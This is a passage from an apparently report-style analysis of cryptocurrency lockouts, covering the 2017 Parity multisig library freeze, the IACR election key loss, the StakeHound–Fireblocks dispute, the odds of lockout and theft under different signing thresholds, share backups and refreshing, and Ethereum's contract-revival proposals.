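The rules must also limit how long a stop can last. Ahmadvand and colleagues give at most a middle grade to a stop that has neither an automatic end nor a way for users to exit, and describe an indefinite freeze as "itself a denial of withdrawal". But a stop that ends too soon can reopen the bridge while a thief still has the keys. Sky Mavis needed two days to replace its validators, so a one-day stop with no extension would have been too short.

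One solution would be to let any two of five holders stop the bridge for a day, and require four of the five to extend the stop. Two dishonest holders could then stop the bridge only briefly, as long as the rules kept them from starting a new stop as soon as the first ended. But if two holders were unreachable during a real theft, the other three could not extend the stop, and payments would resume the next day.

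## Checking the code every wallet relies on: the Parity freeze

On 6 November 2017 a stranger locked the owners of 587 Parity wallets out of 513,774.16 ether by deleting a shared program that all the wallets relied on. The stranger did this through a function that had been left open by mistake. No owner had lost a key or had one stolen, and nobody had gathered the number of signatures that any wallet required.

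### One library for every wallet

Parity Technologies, which made Ethereum software, offered a multisig wallet. The fee for publishing a contract on Ethereum rises with the size of the program, so Parity split the wallet in two. The law firm Proskauer describes a small "stub" contract for each wallet and a single, much larger "library" contract that all the wallets shared. Each stub held the wallet's ether, its list of owners and the number of approvals required, and relied on the library for most of the instructions for using them.

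A payment therefore went through both contracts:

1. An owner sent a payment request to the wallet.
2. The wallet forwarded the request to the library, whose address was a fixed part of the wallet's code.
3. The library's instructions ran on the wallet's own records. They counted the approvals and, if there were enough, sent the ether.

Ethereum calls this kind of forwarding a delegatecall. According to the security company OpenZeppelin, it works as if the library's code had been copied into the wallet. The owners could not switch to another library, because the address was fixed.

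### July 2017: a thief rewrites the list of owners

Each new wallet ran a library function called initWallet to record its owners and the threshold. The function was supposed to run only once, but wallets forwarded unrecognised requests to the library, and initWallet did not check whether a wallet already had owners, so anyone could run it again.

On 19 July 2017 a thief took 153,037 ether, worth more than $30 million, from three wallets belonging to the projects Edgeless Casino, Swarm City and æternity. Palladino (2017) explains that each theft took two transactions. The first replaced the wallet's owners with the thief's address and set the approval threshold to one, and the second moved the money. *An In-Depth Look at the Parity Multisig Bug* (2017), a post on the cryptocurrency security blog Hacking Distributed, puts the fee for taking 26,793 ether from one of the wallets at about 60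 cents.

A group of volunteers then used the same flaw to empty the other vulnerable wallets before the thief could. They collected more than 377,105 ether and other tokens worth $78 million, and promised to return everything. About 71% of the ether taken that day went to these rescuers. The rescuers had time because each wallet had its own records, so the thief had to attack them one by one. The programmer Qureshi judged from the transaction times that the thief was working by hand, while the rescuers used scripts.

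Earlier reviews had not caught the flaw. It was already in the code when Parity added the contract to its public repository in December 2016, and Qureshi says the code had gone through extensive peer review. Hacking Distributed's *Parity's Wallet Bug is not Alone* (2017) reports that its author had found and fixed a bug with the same root cause in BitGo's multisig wallet a year earlier.

### A repair that left the library open

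Parity published a new library on 20 July. Its version of initWallet ran only if a contract had no recorded owners. This protected the wallets, but the library was also a contract with its own records, and nobody had set it up.

| Where someone called initWallet | Records the check used | Owners on record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a wallet in use | The wallet's | One or more | Refused |
| On the library itself | The library's | None | Allowed |

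For almost 109 days, anyone could have become the library's owner. Anyone could have discovered this from the code and the number of owners, which were public on the blockchain. But someone who checked only a wallet would have found the right owners and threshold.

A skipped set-up step also caused the fault in Ronin's 2024 upgrade. OpenZeppelin's (2026) review of security problems in 2025 still has a heading for "Unset Initialization Flags".

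### 6 November 2017

mattcondon (2017), in *Parity Wallet Hack 2*, reconstructed the events from the ledger and from GitHub, the site where Parity kept its code. All times are in UTC.

1. At 14:33:47 a user called devops199 ran initWallet on the library and became its owner. The transaction data, which the security researcher Mueller reproduces, set the number of approvals required to zero.
2. At 15:25:21 the same user ran a function called kill. It found an owner's address and no need for further approvals, so it deleted the library's code.
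3. At 15:54:34 devops199 reported the deletion on GitHub under the title "anyone can kill your contract".
4. At 19:51 Parity published a warning and said it was investigating.

Each wallet still had its ether, its list of owners and its threshold, but the code for counting approvals and sending money was gone. The wallets kept forwarding requests to the library's address, which was now empty. On Ethereum, a delegatecall to an empty address does nothing and reports success. The wallets therefore returned "true" for every address when someone checked whether it was an owner, as devops199 noted in *anyone can kill your contract* on GitHub. The user feared that somebody might exploit this, but the function that could have moved the money no longer existed.

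The few lines of code that accepted deposits were in the wallets themselves and still worked, so anyone who paid into a frozen wallet added to the loss.

The threshold made no difference, so a 1-of-20 wallet would have frozen just like a 3-of-3 wallet. A single transaction disabled all 587 wallets, which left no time for a rescue like the one in July.

The Web3 Foundation, which was raising money for the Polkadot blockchain, had about 306,000 of the frozen ether in a single wallet, or 60% of the total. Fortune (2017) reported early estimates of $150 million to $280 million for all the wallets, and Parity called the totals then circulating speculative. At the price of $330.50 per ether given in Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago*, the frozen ether was worth about $170 million, so the $300 million in the headline was much too high.

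### Was it an accident?

devops199 wrote on GitHub, "I accidentally killed it." The ledger records that the user ran two functions about 52 minutes apart, but not what the user expected them to do. mattcondon thought devops199 had been experimenting with the method from the July theft and did not blame the user. Kosta Popov, whose company Cappasity had about $1 million in a frozen wallet, traced the user's transactions and called them deliberate.

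Nobody gained any of the frozen ether, which is consistent with either an accident or a failed theft. The kill function sends a contract's ether to an address the caller chooses, and devops199 chose the address that had just become the owner. Someone who mistook the library for a full wallet and wanted to empty it would have done the same. Parity had left the function open to anyone, whatever their motive.

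### The August suggestion

In August, three months before the freeze, a GitHub contributor called 3esmit suggested a remedy, which was to have the library run initWallet on itself when Parity published it. Parity considered this a "convenience enhancement", added it to the source code and left it to be deployed in a regular update. This is Parity's own account, as quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Parity Publishes Post Mortem on devops199 Hack that Froze $172 Million*.

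Naked Security and Proskauer describe 3esmit's message as a warning about the flaw. Parity mentions only a recommended code change in its account, so it is unclear whether 3esmit had recognized the danger or had just noticed a missing step.

Protecting the existing wallets required someone to initialise the library they already used, which took one transaction. As mattcondon points out, anyone could have locked it this way. Even a prompt update would not have protected these wallets, because a corrected library would have had a new address and they could only use the old one.

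The settings would have mattered, though. *Finding The Greedy, Prodigal, and Suicidal Contracts at Scale* (Nikolić, Kolluri and colleagues, 2018) gives simplified code in which whoever runs the set-up function becomes an owner. If Parity had run it with a threshold of one, strangers could no longer have deleted the library, but anyone who stole Parity's key could have. A threshold of two, with an address that nobody has the key to as the second owner, would have been safer because no one could have collected two approvals.

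### A function the library did not need

A kill function can be useful in a wallet, because the owners may want to retire the wallet and collect the remaining funds. The library held no funds, so deleting it could only harm the wallets that relied on it.

Parity, quoted by Naked Security, explained that it made "as few changes as possible" when it turned the original wallet into a library, because auditors had already reviewed that code. The library therefore kept both the need for initialisation and the function for retiring a wallet. But the audit had covered the code as a wallet, and once it became a library, the same function could disable hundreds of wallets belonging to other people. mattcondon adds that nobody audited the quick repair in July.

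Removing the function would have been a more robust fix than guarding it. A stranger could still have become the library's owner, but would have had no kill function to run. Parity could also have used the special form for libraries in Solidity, the contract's programming language. A library in that form cannot store changeable records, so there would have been no owner to replace. OpenZeppelin suggested another safeguard, a check that makes the library refuse any call that does not come through a wallet.

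The wallets' owners had little prospect of compensation from Parity. Proskauer noted that the software was free and its licence disclaimed liability, and thought a negligence claim might be difficult to win. Owners who trusted a supplier's library therefore stood to bear most of the loss if it failed.

### What the 2018 review left out

After the freeze, Parity stopped letting users create new multisig wallets with its software and said it was commissioning an outside audit of all its sensitive code. *Parity Security Assessment* (Feist, Little and Ying, 2018) describes a review that the security company Trail of Bits carried out between 8 January and 23 February 2018. According to a footnote, the review did not cover the multisig wallet contract.

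The review came two months too late to prevent the freeze, and there may have been good reason to leave out a wallet that Parity no longer offered. But as with AFX's audit, a checker who read only the title could easily assume the review covered more than it did.

In the code they did review, Feist and colleagues found 28 problems, three of them severe. Two resembled the causes of the freeze. In one, a contract had a value that nobody had initialised and nobody could later change. In the other, the code didn't check that a contract exists. They also recommended automated tests for all of Parity's Solidity code.

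### Searching for contracts that anyone can kill

Programs can look for this kind of fault. Nikolić and colleagues built one called MAIAN, which searches a contract's compiled code for three faults: a stranger can destroy the contract, a stranger can take its ether, or the contract accepts ether that it can never release.

MAIAN tries sequences of up to three calls, because testing one call at a time would have missed the Parity fault. The kill function rejected calls from strangers, so it would have passed a test on its own, and initWallet did no harm by itself. MAIAN treats the caller's inputs as unknowns and works out which values would get past each check. When it finds a sequence that reaches a fault, it computes actual input values and, for the first two faults, replays the attack on a private copy of the blockchain. The analysis took about ten seconds per contract on average.

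Nikolić and colleagues ran MAIAN on all 970,898 contracts on Ethereum up to 26 December 2017. It flagged 34,200, many of them copies of one another, and the researchers checked a sample of the flagged contracts.

| Fault | Contracts flagged | Contracts checked | Estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can destroy the contract | 1,495 | 1,423 | 99% |
| Anyone can take its ether | 1,504 | 1,253 | 97% |
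| It locks ether for good | 31,201 | 1,083 | 69% |
| All | 34,200 | 3,759 | 89% |

The 69% is partly an extrapolation. Of the distinct programs flagged for locking ether, 1,058 had no instruction that could send any, and tests confirmed that all but one of these could receive it. The other 466 had such an instruction. Nikolić and colleagues could read the source code of only 25 of these, and all 25 were false alarms. If the rest were also false alarms, 69% of the distinct programs were correctly flagged. Nikolić and colleagues also report 3,686 confirmed faults among the 3,759 contracts checked, which would be 98%. This is higher than the 89% because the 89% uses the extrapolated 69%, whereas almost all of the locking contracts they checked were confirmed.

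MAIAN did detect the flaw in the Parity library, but only after the library had been deleted. Nikolić and colleagues ran the replay from a point on the ledger 2,518 blocks before the deletion and confirmed that any account could kill the library. They published the result in February 2018.

Mueller had already written about detecting unprotected kill functions a couple of weeks before the freeze. Afterwards his program, Mythril, also flagged the library. Mythril lists the records that anyone can change, then checks whether changing them is enough to reach the kill instruction. A scan before the freeze could have led someone to initialise the library in time.

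A MAIAN scan would still not have shown how much depended on the library, because MAIAN analyses each contract separately and does not follow calls into other contracts. It could report that anyone could kill the library, but not that 587 wallets relied on it. The library would have been one entry in a list of 1,495. MAIAN's automatic test for locked ether could not have confirmed that the wallets were frozen either. A contract passes that test only if it has none of three instructions that might release ether, and every Parity wallet contains one of them, delegatecall.

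Nikolić and colleagues also found 853 addresses that held ether but had no code. At 294 of them, ether had arrived after the contract was destroyed, so people do send ether to contracts that can no longer release it.

### What Ethereum changed

In 2017 an Ethereum contract could delete itself with an instruction now called SELFDESTRUCT. Hacking Distributed (2017) noted after the freeze that the only possible change to published code was to erase it. The blog recommended that the Solidity compiler warn programmers who used the instruction, especially in a library. Ethereum's developers later restricted the instruction.

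The restriction, EIP-6780, took effect in the Dencun upgrade of March 2024. According to the specification in Ethereum Improvement Proposals, SELFDESTRUCT now deletes a contract only if the same transaction created it. Otherwise, it sends the contract's ether to the chosen address and leaves the code in place. Buterin (2024) concludes in *Next steps in the Purge* that a contract with code at the start of a block has the same code at the end of the block.

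If devops199 had sent the same two transactions after that upgrade, the user would still have become the library's owner, but the wallets would have kept working. The change does not restore the code deleted in 2017. Restoring it would take a hard fork.

The main reason for the change was a planned reorganisation of Ethereum's storage, but the change also risked locking out other users. Some developers had used SELFDESTRUCT for upgrades, deleting a contract and publishing a new version at the same address. In the discussion thread *EIP-6780*, an objector warned that making these contracts impossible to replace could freeze the assets in them. The specification states that this method no longer works and recommends proxies instead.

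A proxy is a forwarding contract like Parity's stub, but in many proxies an administrator can change the address it forwards to. This lets the administrator replace a faulty program, but the administrator, or a thief with the administrator's key, can also switch the proxy to a program that freezes or steals everything.

*EIP-8246* (Bylica, 2026) proposes to remove the last cases in which SELFDESTRUCT can destroy ether. A replay of Ethereum's history found 54 such cases before the Dencun upgrade and only two since. The proposal was still under review and would not affect contracts like Parity's library, which EIP-6780 already protects.

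### Shared code and locked funds since 2017

Forwarding to shared code is still common. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) examined a representative sample of 385 proxies. About 68% only forwarded calls, and the other 32% had a way to switch to a new program. The study suggests that most proxies exist to save on deployment costs, as Parity's stubs did. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) traced 32,186 proxies and found that 97.9% had used only one program, though some of these may have been able to switch and never needed to.

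Funds have also become stuck for reasons unrelated to SELFDESTRUCT. Cryptonews reports Conor Grogan's tally of at least 913,111 ether that is provably out of reach, which excludes most ether lost because of missing private keys. The Web3 Foundation's Parity wallet makes up about a third of the tally. Another 11,500 ether belonged to Akutars, a digital art project whose contract had an error. Grogan's tally comes to $3.43 billion, and at the same price per ether, the ether in all 587 Parity wallets would be worth about $1.9 billion.

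In November 2024 a user sent $25 million in tokens to a module, an add-on program for a multisig wallet, instead of the wallet itself. The Block's *A crypto user sent $25 million to the wrong address* (2024) reported that the tokens were stuck unless Renzo, the company that issued them, upgraded its contract. The wallet's owners could not release the tokens by signing, because the module had no way to send them on.

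### Components outside the key count

In the Parity freeze, a component that was not among the keys disabled all of them at once. The library had no vote on any payment, so it appeared in no wallet's m-of-n rule, yet every payment needed it. The list of dependencies used for the later thefts would include such a component, but a checker has to look for it by following a payment through the code:

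1. Trace one release from the owner's request to the payment, and write down every contract and program that it passes through.
2. For each one, list everyone who can delete, replace, pause or take ownership of it. If nobody has initialised it, that may be anyone.
3. Count the keys that would stop working without it, and check whether that is enough for a lockout.
4. Find out whether the owners could switch to a replacement, and whether the instructions for switching are stored somewhere that would survive the failure.

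For Parity's wallets, the answer to the second step would have been "anyone", to the third "all of them" and to the fourth "no". A function for changing the library's address would not have helped if Parity had put it in the library, because it would have disappeared with the rest of the code.

A checker can also rehearse the failure. In the summer of 2017, someone could have deleted the library on a private copy of the blockchain, like the one Nikolić and colleagues used, and then tried to make a withdrawal using every key.

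## Keeping enough key shares usable

The owners of Parity's wallets kept their keys but lost the program that counted them. A lockout can also happen when the program works but too few keys are usable. This can happen without an attacker, if someone mislays a file or a backup turns out to be unreadable. Once n − m + 1 keys have been lost this way, the remaining keys are useless.

### An election that nobody could count

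In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the main academic conferences on cryptography, could not read the result of its election. This case is closer to weight escrow than the bridge thefts are, because the election trustees shared a decryption key.

IACR ran the election for seven posts on Helios, an open-source system that encrypts the ballots. According to the association's statement, which Gutmann (2025) copied to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure*, the three election committee members each held part of the key material, and all three had to take part in decrypting the tally. In *REACTIVE*, a paper on election trustees, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira explain that each trustee picks a secret number and that the decryption key is the sum of these numbers, which nobody ever computes. The toy signature key worked the same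 way, with the 7 split into 4, 9 and 14.

One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his key. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that voting ran from 17 October to 16 November. The IACR announced the failure on 21 November and blamed "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", but did not say when it happened. Trustees create their keys before the vote and need them only after it closes, so a key lost on the first day could have gone unnoticed for a month.

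The IACR voided the election and began a new one the same day, with the same candidates and voters. Yung resigned as trustee, and Michel Abdalla, whose term as the association's president was ending, replaced him. The lockout delayed the result by about a month because members could vote again, but the owners of a locked wallet cannot start over in this way.

For the new election, the IACR adopted a 2-of-3 rule and clearer written procedures for trustees. heise online's *WTF* describes the new rule as a slight weakening of security. Two trustees could now collude to read individual votes, which the old rule prevented. One reader asked about this in a comment on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Another proposed a 3-of-5 rule, which would still require three colluders and could survive the loss of two keys.

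Helios has no built-in m-of-n option, according to *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. Benaloh and colleagues describe a simple workaround for three trustees at a table, where each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each trustee then has two of the three keys, and any two trustees together have all three.

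### The odds of a lockout

Suppose each key has an independent 5% chance of being lost over some period, and that nobody can replace it. Under an 8-of-9 rule, the owners keep access only if they lose no keys or one, so the chance of a lockout is

1 − 0.95⁹ − 9 × 0.05 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.071.

The table gives the same calculation for other rules. For comparison, the last column assumes that each key also has an independent 5% chance of being stolen.

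| Rule | Lost keys needed for lockout | Chance of lockout | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 0.0033% | 0.0033% |
| 8-of-9 | 2 | 7.1% | about 1 in 3 billion |
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 14.3% | 0.013% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

One person with a single key would have a 5% risk of lockout, so the IACR's original 3-of-3 rule nearly tripled the risk. Benaloh and colleagues call this method "even more fragile" than a single key. Going from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 makes a lockout about 20 times less likely and a theft 58 times more likely. A 3-of-5 rule makes both less likely than 2-of-3 does, but the IACR would have to find two more trustees.

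After the 2022 theft, Ronin's bridge raised its signature requirement from five of nine to eight of nine. If its keys had been irreplaceable, this change would have increased the risk of lockout about 2,100-fold, from 0.0033% to 7.1%.

Losing validator keys is less serious because whoever governs the bridge can replace a lost key on the contract's list of public keys. Withdrawals then stop only if two keys are missing at the same time. If the 5% is a yearly risk and operators notice each loss at once and replace the key within two days, the chance of this is about 0.1% a year. Even then, withdrawals can restart once someone replaces a key. But if the replacement itself needs eight of the nine signatures, the operators have to replace the first lost key before they lose a second, because the seven remaining keys can't approve a replacement.

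A divided decryption key has no such list, and only that key can open a file encrypted with it. The holders can issue new shares of the same key only while they still have enough of the old ones.

### Two keys at one company

In June 2021 StakeHound, a company that pledged ether to the Ethereum network to earn rewards, sued Fireblocks, which makes custody technology. According to The Block's *Staking company serves Fireblocks with a lawsuit over private keys*, StakeHound could no longer reach 38,178 ether, worth about $75 million. By StakeHound's account, moving the ether required three of four keys, and Fireblocks had lost two.

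Losing Fireblocks' two keys was enough to cause a lockout, although a thief who stole both would still have needed a third. If four separate parties had held the keys, each with a 5% risk of loss, the chance of a lockout would have been 1.4%. If one company holds two of the keys and has a 5% chance of losing both together, the chance of a lockout rises to about 5.2%. Multichain had a more extreme form of the same weakness because it depended on one person's cloud account.

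To count controllers for lockout, a checker finds the smallest group of parties that has the only copies of n − m + 1 keys. At StakeHound that group was a single party, although a thief would have had to breach at least two.

StakeHound and Fireblocks disagree about whose fault the loss was. StakeHound alleges that a Fireblocks employee failed to back up the keys, which were then deleted. Fireblocks says it found during a regular disaster recovery drill on 29 April 2021 that it could not decrypt a set of key shares in its backup. It denies that it had any contractual duty to store them and points out that its standard licence requires customers to back up their keys themselves or hire another company to do it.

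StakeHound sued Fireblocks for 245.5 million shekels in the Tel Aviv District Court (Orbach, *Cryptocurrency security company Fireblocks sued for losing $75 million worth of ETH*, 2021). StakeHound's lawyers called the lawsuit the first of its kind in Israel (Gornitzky, *Our firm filed a US$75 million claim on behalf of Swiss Stakehound*, 2021).

Fireblocks discovered the problem during the drill, possibly long after it arose. If the two companies had run the same drill before any ether depended on the keys, they would only have had to make new keys after a failure. Fireblocks' description also points to a weakness of encrypted backups. Whoever restores one needs another key, which the owner also has to keep safe somewhere outside the backup.

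### Lockouts that outsiders cannot see

A theft from a blockchain wallet appears on the ledger as a transaction, but a lockout can't be distinguished from saving because the balance stays unchanged whether the owner has lost the keys or is simply not spending.

This matters most when a company holds assets for other people. In June 2023 Nevada's financial regulator asked a court to put Prime Trust, a custodian in Las Vegas, into receivership. The regulator alleged that Prime Trust had lost access to wallets containing tens of millions of dollars and had then used customers' funds to buy cryptocurrency (Kharif, 2023). If that is right, losing access to some wallets led to a risk for customers generally.

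*Court approves NFID petition to place Prime Trust LLC in receivership* (Williams, 2023) reports that the regulator filed the petition with Prime Trust's consent, citing concerns about insolvency. In July the court appointed a temporary receiver to run the company.

Prime Trust's customers could not have learned from the balances that the company had lost access to the wallets, whatever signing rule the wallets had. An auditor could have checked whether the company still had enough working keys by asking it to make a small payment from each wallet.

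### What a backup costs

A second copy of a key protects against loss but gives thieves another target. Benaloh and colleagues note that copying keys is less dangerous when every key is needed, because a thief then has to find a copy of each.

Suppose each holder keeps a second copy of their key in a separate place, and each copy independently has a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen. The holder loses the key only if both copies are lost, so the chance of loss falls from 5% to 0.25%. But a thief needs only one copy, so the chance of theft rises from 5% to 9.75%.

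| Rule | Chance of lockout with backups | Chance of theft with backups |
|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | negligible (was 0.0033%) | 0.079% (was 0.0033%) |
| 8-of-9 | 0.02% (was 7.1%) | about 1 in 15 million (was 1 in 3 billion) |
| 3-of-3 | 0.75% (was 14.3%) | 0.093% (was 0.013%) |
| 2-of-3 | 0.002% (was 0.7%) | 2.7% (was 0.7%) |

Backups help most under high thresholds, where a lockout is likely and a theft is not. With a 5-of-9 threshold, they make theft 24 times more likely to prevent a lockout that was already very unlikely. This reasoning assumes the nine keys are independent.

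A 3-of-3 rule with backups has almost the same risk of lockout as a 2-of-3 rule without them, and about an eighth of the risk of theft. So the IACR could have kept its old rule and asked each trustee to store a second copy. But if the trustees give the copies to one another, as in the arrangement at the table, two of them are enough to collude. Benaloh and colleagues also mention schemes in which trustees work in pairs and both members of a pair keep the same key. With three pairs, it still takes three people to collude, and the scheme still works unless both members of one pair lose their copies.

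### Testing before the key is needed

A backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work, as Fireblocks found. Regular tests also show when a holder has lost a share, while enough others remain to replace it.

The benefit depends on how often the holders test. In the 8-of-9 example, each share has a 5% chance of being lost in a year. If holders discover losses only in tests and replace any missing share immediately, a lockout requires losing two shares between consecutive tests.

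| Tests | Chance of lockout in a year |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 7.1% |
| Every three months | 2.2% |
| Every month | 0.8% |

Each test also increases the risk of theft. A share kept on paper in a safe is hard to steal, but a monthly test requires someone to take it out and enter it into a computer, where malicious software could copy it. A full rehearsal that assembles the key on one machine is even riskier.

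Holders can avoid that by testing shares separately. In Belenios, another voting system, each trustee publishes a mathematical proof that they know their share. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing about the share. Trustees do this when they create the key, but holders of a long-lived key could repeat such a proof on a schedule. This would confirm that the working copy exists but would not test the backup, so holders should occasionally restore the backup on an offline machine and produce the proof from it.

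A test of key shares can come too late to save data that is already encrypted. If the IACR's trustees had checked their keys halfway through the voting, they would have found the loss earlier and restarted sooner. But the ballots already cast would still have been unreadable, because decrypting them required all three trustees' keys.

### Replacing a holder and refreshing the shares

People retire and organisations close, so a scheme that lasts for years will need new holders. In a multisig wallet, the remaining owners can approve a change to the contract's list of keys so that a departing owner's key no longer counts towards approvals.

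Replacing a holder is harder with a divided decryption key. The departing holder can pass the share to a successor but may keep a copy, and nobody can prove that a copy has been deleted. If all nine holders of a 5-of-9 key are replaced once, and the former holders keep copies and guard them as well as their successors do, there are two copies of every share. The chance of theft then rises to 0.079%, the same as with backups.

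Refreshing the shares solves most of this problem. The holders change every share and leave the key itself alone, so there is no need to encrypt the file again. The 2-of-3 example from earlier used a line with a height of 5, the secret, at position 0. Its shares were 8, 11 and 14, with all arithmetic in remainders after division by 17. To refresh them:

1. The holders create a second line whose height at position 0 is zero. With a slope of 6, its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 12 and 1.
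2. Each holder adds the new height to their old share, which gives 14, 6 and 15.
3. Each holder deletes the old share.

Any two of the new shares still give 5, because the second line added nothing at position 0. An old share no longer works with a new one. For example, combining the old 8 at position 1 with the new 6 at position 2 gives a line whose height at position 0 is 10, which is the wrong secret. In a real scheme, each holder contributes a random line with height 0 at position 0, so nobody knows the total change.

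If a holder is leaving, the others can create a share for the successor during the refresh. Refreshing shares, like Chainflip's regular key changes, hinders a thief who steals shares slowly but not a fast automated attack.

The deletion in the last step matters because any two of the old shares still reveal the secret. If a former holder of a 5-of-9 key has kept one old share, that share and four others that current holders forgot to delete are enough to reveal the secret.

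Refreshing can also cause the lockout it is meant to prevent, because a holder who misses it is left with a share that no longer works with the others. If two of nine holders are unreachable when the other seven refresh their shares and delete the old ones, only seven shares still work together. Until the absent holders get new shares, losing three of those seven would cause a lockout, whereas before the refresh it would have taken the loss of five of the nine.

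Refreshing shares is also complicated because it needs the same kind of private exchange between holders as jointly generating a threshold key. Benaloh and colleagues report that in elections, this requires all the trustees to be present at once or come back for several rounds, with secure channels to one another. The simple method that Helios uses takes about a dozen lines of Python, whereas even an expert may be uncomfortable reviewing the threshold version during a key ceremony.

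Threshold methods are also easy to get wrong. Benaloh and colleagues found that one published method for elections was insecure. In their 3-of-3 example, two dishonest trustees could get the honest third trustee to accept a key that one of the two already knew in full, and all of the third trustee's checks would have passed.

### Lost shares and withheld shares

Helios's public election page showed that two IACR trustees had supplied their decryption material and one had not. Anyone could therefore confirm that a share was missing, but had to rely on the association's word for the reason. In any such scheme, a share is equally unavailable whether its holder has lost it or refuses to use it.

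When a key holder refuses to use their share, the other holders can negotiate, offer payment or go to court, and the share will still work if they succeed. No agreement can restore a share that has been destroyed.

Unlike a lost share, a withheld share also gives its holder bargaining power. Under 3-of-3, any one holder can demand something in return for cooperating. Two holders must act together to do this under 8-of-9, and five must under 5-of-9. A withheld share can still contribute to a theft.

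Holders should therefore replace a lost share as soon as they can. If someone withholds a share, the others can go ahead without that holder, or they can refresh the shares and leave the holder out, which makes the withheld share useless. Either option requires at least m other holders who are willing to act. Excluding a holder is drastic, because the same m holders could use it to expel someone whose objection was justified.

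Regular tests make it somewhat easier to tell whether a holder has lost a share or is withholding it. A holder who has missed several tests has probably lost the share. If a holder passed a test last week and now reports the share missing, the report may be true, but the other holders have no way to check.

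## Deciding in advance who can undo a lockout

The owners of the frozen Parity wallets had not agreed in advance on who could restore their access, so they could only ask Ethereum's users to change the ledger. The dispute over that change began in December 2017, and the ether is still frozen.

### Why it took a hard fork

The wallets could work again only if code reappeared at the library's old address, because that address was fixed in every wallet. In 2017 Ethereum computed a new contract's address from its creator's address and a counter that rose with each transaction the creator sent. The counter had risen since Parity published the library, so Parity could not put new code at the same address.

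Ethereum later added a second way to create contracts, which made possible the same-address upgrades described earlier. It computes the address from the creator's address, a number the creator chooses and the contract's initial code. A participant in *EIP-XXXX*, a recent forum thread about restoring the library, suggested searching for a combination that gives the library's address. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible addresses, so a million graphics processors, each trying a billion combinations a second, would need about 5 × 10²⁵ years. (The proposal's author estimated 10²⁷ years.)

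Parity could not edit the ledger either. Every computer on the network has its own copy and compares it with the others through hashes, short numbers computed from the data. A participant in the 2018 forum thread *EIP-999* explains that people can alter their own copy, but the other computers will detect the difference and reject the change. To restore the code, users would have to adopt new software that made the same edit at the same moment, which is called a hard fork. Anyone who refused would stay on the old chain, which could split Ethereum in two.

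### Four ways to revive a contract

In 2016, Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, proposed a general way to recover stuck ether. Under Ethereum Improvement Proposal 156 (EIP-156), users would agree once on which kinds of loss qualified, and the software would apply the rule automatically. In August 2017, a participant in the discussion of the proposal counted more than 3,500 ether in about 300 contracts that had no code. Ethereum did not adopt the proposal.

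On 7 December 2017, a month after the freeze, Parity's Afri Schoedon described four ways to put new code at a destroyed contract's address (*Contract revival EIP specification drafts*, written as 5chdn, 2017).

| Variant | Who could install new code | Safeguard | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Creator of the destroyed contract | None | A dishonest creator could install harmful code |
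| B | The same creator | The code stays inactive for 500,000 blocks, about 90 days | If the new code is harmful, the funds stay locked |
| C | The same creator | The code affects a wallet only if the wallet's creator agrees | A wallet's creator may not be its owner |
| D | Anyone | Each wallet's creator chooses which new code it uses | A wallet's creator may not be its owner |

A comment below the draft shows why the difference between creators and owners mattered. After the July 2017 theft, the rescuers emptied the vulnerable wallets and then destroyed them. A project called OmiseGo later sent tokens to their addresses. The commenter asked whether these tokens would go to the wallets' creators, their former owners, the rescuers, Parity or whoever acted first if the wallets were restored.

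Hacking Distributed objected more broadly that a general power to revive destroyed contracts would endanger contracts that had been safe. Programmers and auditors had judged contracts assuming that nobody could replace published code, only erase it, so they might have to redo much of their work.

In one of the blog's examples, an exchange has a contract that only its owner, Bob, can destroy. His employee Dave published the contract with a temporary key, which gives Dave no power over it. If Bob destroys the contract in an emergency, some programs may keep sending money to its address. Under the old rules that money is stuck, but under variant A Dave could use the temporary key to install code that pays him the money.

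Another example is Town Crier, a service that supplied outside data to contracts. Its operators could shut it down but could not falsify its answers. Variant A would have let them destroy its contract and install another at the same trusted address to send false data. Variant D would have let strangers do something similar. If a destroyed contract still owned tokens, a miner could have installed new code at its address before anyone else and transferred the tokens away, because token contracts identify an owner only by its address.

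Hacking Distributed recommended treating past losses separately from future contracts. A replacement mechanism for new contracts would let users see, before depositing anything, whether the code could change. For past losses, the community would review a list of specific contracts over a long period, then offer users a fork that restored only those. Neither the Ethereum Foundation nor the companies that write Ethereum software, including Parity, would officially support the fork. The post took no position on whether to recover the money.

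Several commenters on Schoedon's draft also preferred a fork for the library alone. One was 3esmit, who three months before the freeze had suggested initialising the library. Nick Johnson, an Ethereum developer, warned that the four variants could have dangerous and unpredictable results. CoinDesk (2017) reported that Parity had stopped working on the variants by 15 December.

### A procedure that needed people to run it

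In February 2018, the next attempt, EIP-867, proposed a standard procedure for recovery requests. One of its supporters wrote in the *EIP-999* thread that applicants would have to prove to "a reasonable human" that the funds were clearly theirs and inaccessible because of human error. Editors would check that each request was complete, and developers would then decide whether to include it in their software.

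Yoichi Hirai, one of those editors, had already blocked EIP-867 when he resigned that month. According to CoinDesk's *Ethereum Developer Resigns as Code Editor Citing Legal Concerns* (2018), he feared it might violate a Japanese law against computer fraud, which covers creating data in order to cause the mishandling of someone else's affairs. A recovery procedure depends on people who may refuse to take a legal risk for someone else's money, whether or not their fear is justified.

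Another developer, Vlad Zamfir, thought EIP-867 might be too important for the usual process and wanted the community's views first. Other critics expected developers to spend their meetings sorting through hundreds of weak requests.

### EIP-999 and the coin vote

In April 2018 Schoedon proposed EIP-999, which was much narrower. A hard fork would put a patched library that nobody could claim or destroy at the old address, so the owners could use their wallets again.

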